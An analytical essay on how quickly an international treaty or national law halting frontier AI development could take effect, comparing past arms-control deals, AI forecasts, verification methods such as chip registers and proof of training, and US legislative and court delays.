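The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the usual comparison for a worldwide ban on a dangerous technology, took about three years to negotiate and nearly two more to enter into force. Governments have reached temporary or partial agreements faster. The last column of the table shows when an AI agreement would take effect if talks began in January 2027 and went at the same speed.

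| Agreement | Talks | From agreement to effect | How others checked it | Same pace from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | About 3 years | 20 months | International inspectors | 2031 |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | 5 years, the last round under 2 weeks | 2 months | Monitoring from abroad | Late 2031 |
| US–Soviet interim agreement on missiles, 1972 | 2.5 years | 4 months | Spy satellites | Late 2029 |
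| Interim nuclear deal with Iran, 2013 | 6 weeks of formal talks, after secret ones | 8 weeks | Inspectors already in the country | April 2027 |
| Syria's chemical disarmament, 2013 | 3 days | 1 month | International inspectors | February 2027 |

The two fastest cases, Iran and Syria, are not very encouraging, because both were weaker states under a kind of heavy pressure that nobody can put on China. Syria agreed under threat of American airstrikes, but kept some chemical weapons and later used them. Iran's deal was fast partly because inspectors were already there, which is an argument for setting up AI inspections before a crisis.

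The 1972 agreement is a closer match, since it was between two rival superpowers. Richard Nixon concluded it as an executive agreement, and Congress approved it by ordinary majorities in both houses. It froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The negotiators chose launchers because satellites could count silos and submarines but not warheads. Both countries then put more warheads on each missile, so their arsenals kept growing within the limit. Under a cap on training compute, developers would similarly look for better training methods, which satellites couldn't detect either.

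### How long there may be

The AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026. Every author now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development a great deal. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast saw only a 50% chance of AI replacing the best researchers before 2029.

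If they are right, only an agreement as fast as the bottom two in the table would arrive in time. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for such a large change. But they have followed this question closely for years, and the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually good results of its latest model to more computing power and organizational investment. But in an interview published on November 29, its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said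 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a lot changed in a few weeks or the interview was less precise than the report.

Both groups could be right about the companies they looked at. Google gave no date for superintelligence, and even steady progress at the present rate could reach it before a treaty as slow as the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect. If the cautious view is right, a two- or three-year negotiation is a reasonable gamble, but a five-year one still isn't safe.

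### What inspectors could check today

Existing tools are good at finding large data centers. An H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as 100,000 American homes. Such a site has its own substation and rows of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Heat sensors and utility records can show whether it is running.

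This is enough to police the very largest training runs. At half their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would take about four months to do as much computation as Epoch AI estimates went into Grok 4. A cluster of 1,000 would need more than 30 years, so a cheater could not complete such a run in a single building small enough to escape notice. The cap in MIRI's draft is harder to police, because 1,000 H100s at full speed could reach it in 12 days while using no more power than an ordinary commercial building might. To enforce that cap, inspectors would need a register of chips and the right to enter buildings.

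Export and sales records provide a starting point for the register. Manufacturers know roughly how many chips they have made, which puts an upper limit on how many could be missing. But the records don't show where smuggled chips went, which is what an inspector would want to know.

Power use also gives some idea of what a site is doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. When chips are serving customers, power draw instead follows demand, which is higher by day than at night. An operator who knows the site is being monitored can hide the training rhythm with batteries or useless calculations, so power readings are more useful for flagging a suspicious site than for establishing what it is doing.

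The stronger methods are not ready. A location report is the easiest of the features that engineers might build into chips. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a trusted server within 5 milliseconds must be within 500 kilometers of it. But the chip has to authenticate its reply with a secret key that the owner can't extract, and here the owner may be a government with a well-equipped laboratory and years to try. Most chips now in use would also need new hardware or software before they could take part.

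Proof of training would let a developer show what it had trained without handing over the model. The developer would save records at regular intervals, and a verifier would rerun a random sample of the steps between them. If 1% of the steps were false, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>) of catching at least one. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips, so a verifier has to allow some error, and a cheater can try to keep false steps within that margin. Someone or something trusted by both sides also has to see the secret data. Proof of one training run doesn't rule out another elsewhere, so this method too depends on knowing where the chips are.

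Wildeford estimates that fewer than 100 specialists work full-time on verifying frontier AI. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff, and it inspects a more mature technology with tools it has refined for decades.

### A rough deal now or a sound one later

Wildeford would have the two governments sign a rough deal first and improve the checks later, while MIRI would have them test the checks before any cap becomes binding.

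The risk of a rough deal depends largely on how long it lasts. Suppose a government secretly keeps a tenth of its AI chips working on banned research, and that progress is proportional to the number of chips. In three months it would make as much progress as its whole industry used to make in nine days. In five years it would make six months' worth, which is about the size of the American lead over China by most estimates. Cheating on that scale could therefore ruin a long halt, though it hardly matters in an emergency deal.

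This favors starting with rough checks, provided that the deal covers only what those checks can detect and that governments later replace it with a final agreement. The second condition is doubtful. Negotiators meant the 2013 deal with Iran to last six months, but it stayed in effect for two years while they argued over the final version. The Biological Weapons Convention never got its inspections. A temporary AI deal might also stay in place too long, and hidden research would add up in the meantime.

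One problem with waiting for sound verification is that nobody knows when it will be good enough. Officials who dislike a halt can always ask for another year of tests, as opponents of the nuclear test ban did for decades. Governments also tend not to pay for inspection equipment until they have something to inspect. A deal with imperfect checks seems better if AI is likely to become dangerous within two or three years, because secure chips would not be widespread by then anyway. With ten years, it would make sense to get the checks right first.

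### The same clock for national laws

A national ban, which supporters often present as the quick option, can pass Congress quickly and still go unenforced. In March 2024, the House passed a bill to force the sale or ban of TikTok eight days after its sponsors introduced it, and it became law in April. The company sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January, two days before the ban was to begin. President Trump then took office, told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and kept postponing enforcement through 2025.

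An AI ban would have a harder time at each of these steps. Bills that have not passed expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so Sanders and Casar would then have to start again. In the Senate, opponents can hold up most bills unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to proceed. A bill that passed would still face Trump's veto. If he doesn't change his mind, the earliest a different President could sign a ban is January 20, 2029. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be doing the work of the best AI researchers before then.

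The companies would also go to court. They could argue that a ban on possessing existing models takes their property without compensation, or that model code is speech, as some judges held about encryption software in the 1990s. The TikTok case suggests that courts would weigh national security heavily and might rule within a year. But a judge could suspend parts of the law in the meantime, which could let developers keep training.

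Sanders and Casar would begin their pause at once, without the usual delay. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, for example, but the Act's first rules for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, and the Commission could not fine the companies behind those models until a year after that. A British government with a solid majority can act far faster in an emergency. Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020. Countries like Britain could therefore have a ban in force long before the United States, though their bans would cover much less frontier AI.

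A treaty would probably need an American law as well, so waiting for a treaty doesn't avoid the American delays. If Congress starts on that law only after the signing, the time it takes to pass is added to the time spent negotiating. Congress could instead pass the law in advance and let it take effect when the President certifies that a deal with China is in force. Trump would still have to sign the law, but doing so wouldn't stop any American company that day, and Chinese negotiators would know that the United States could immediately carry out a promise to halt.
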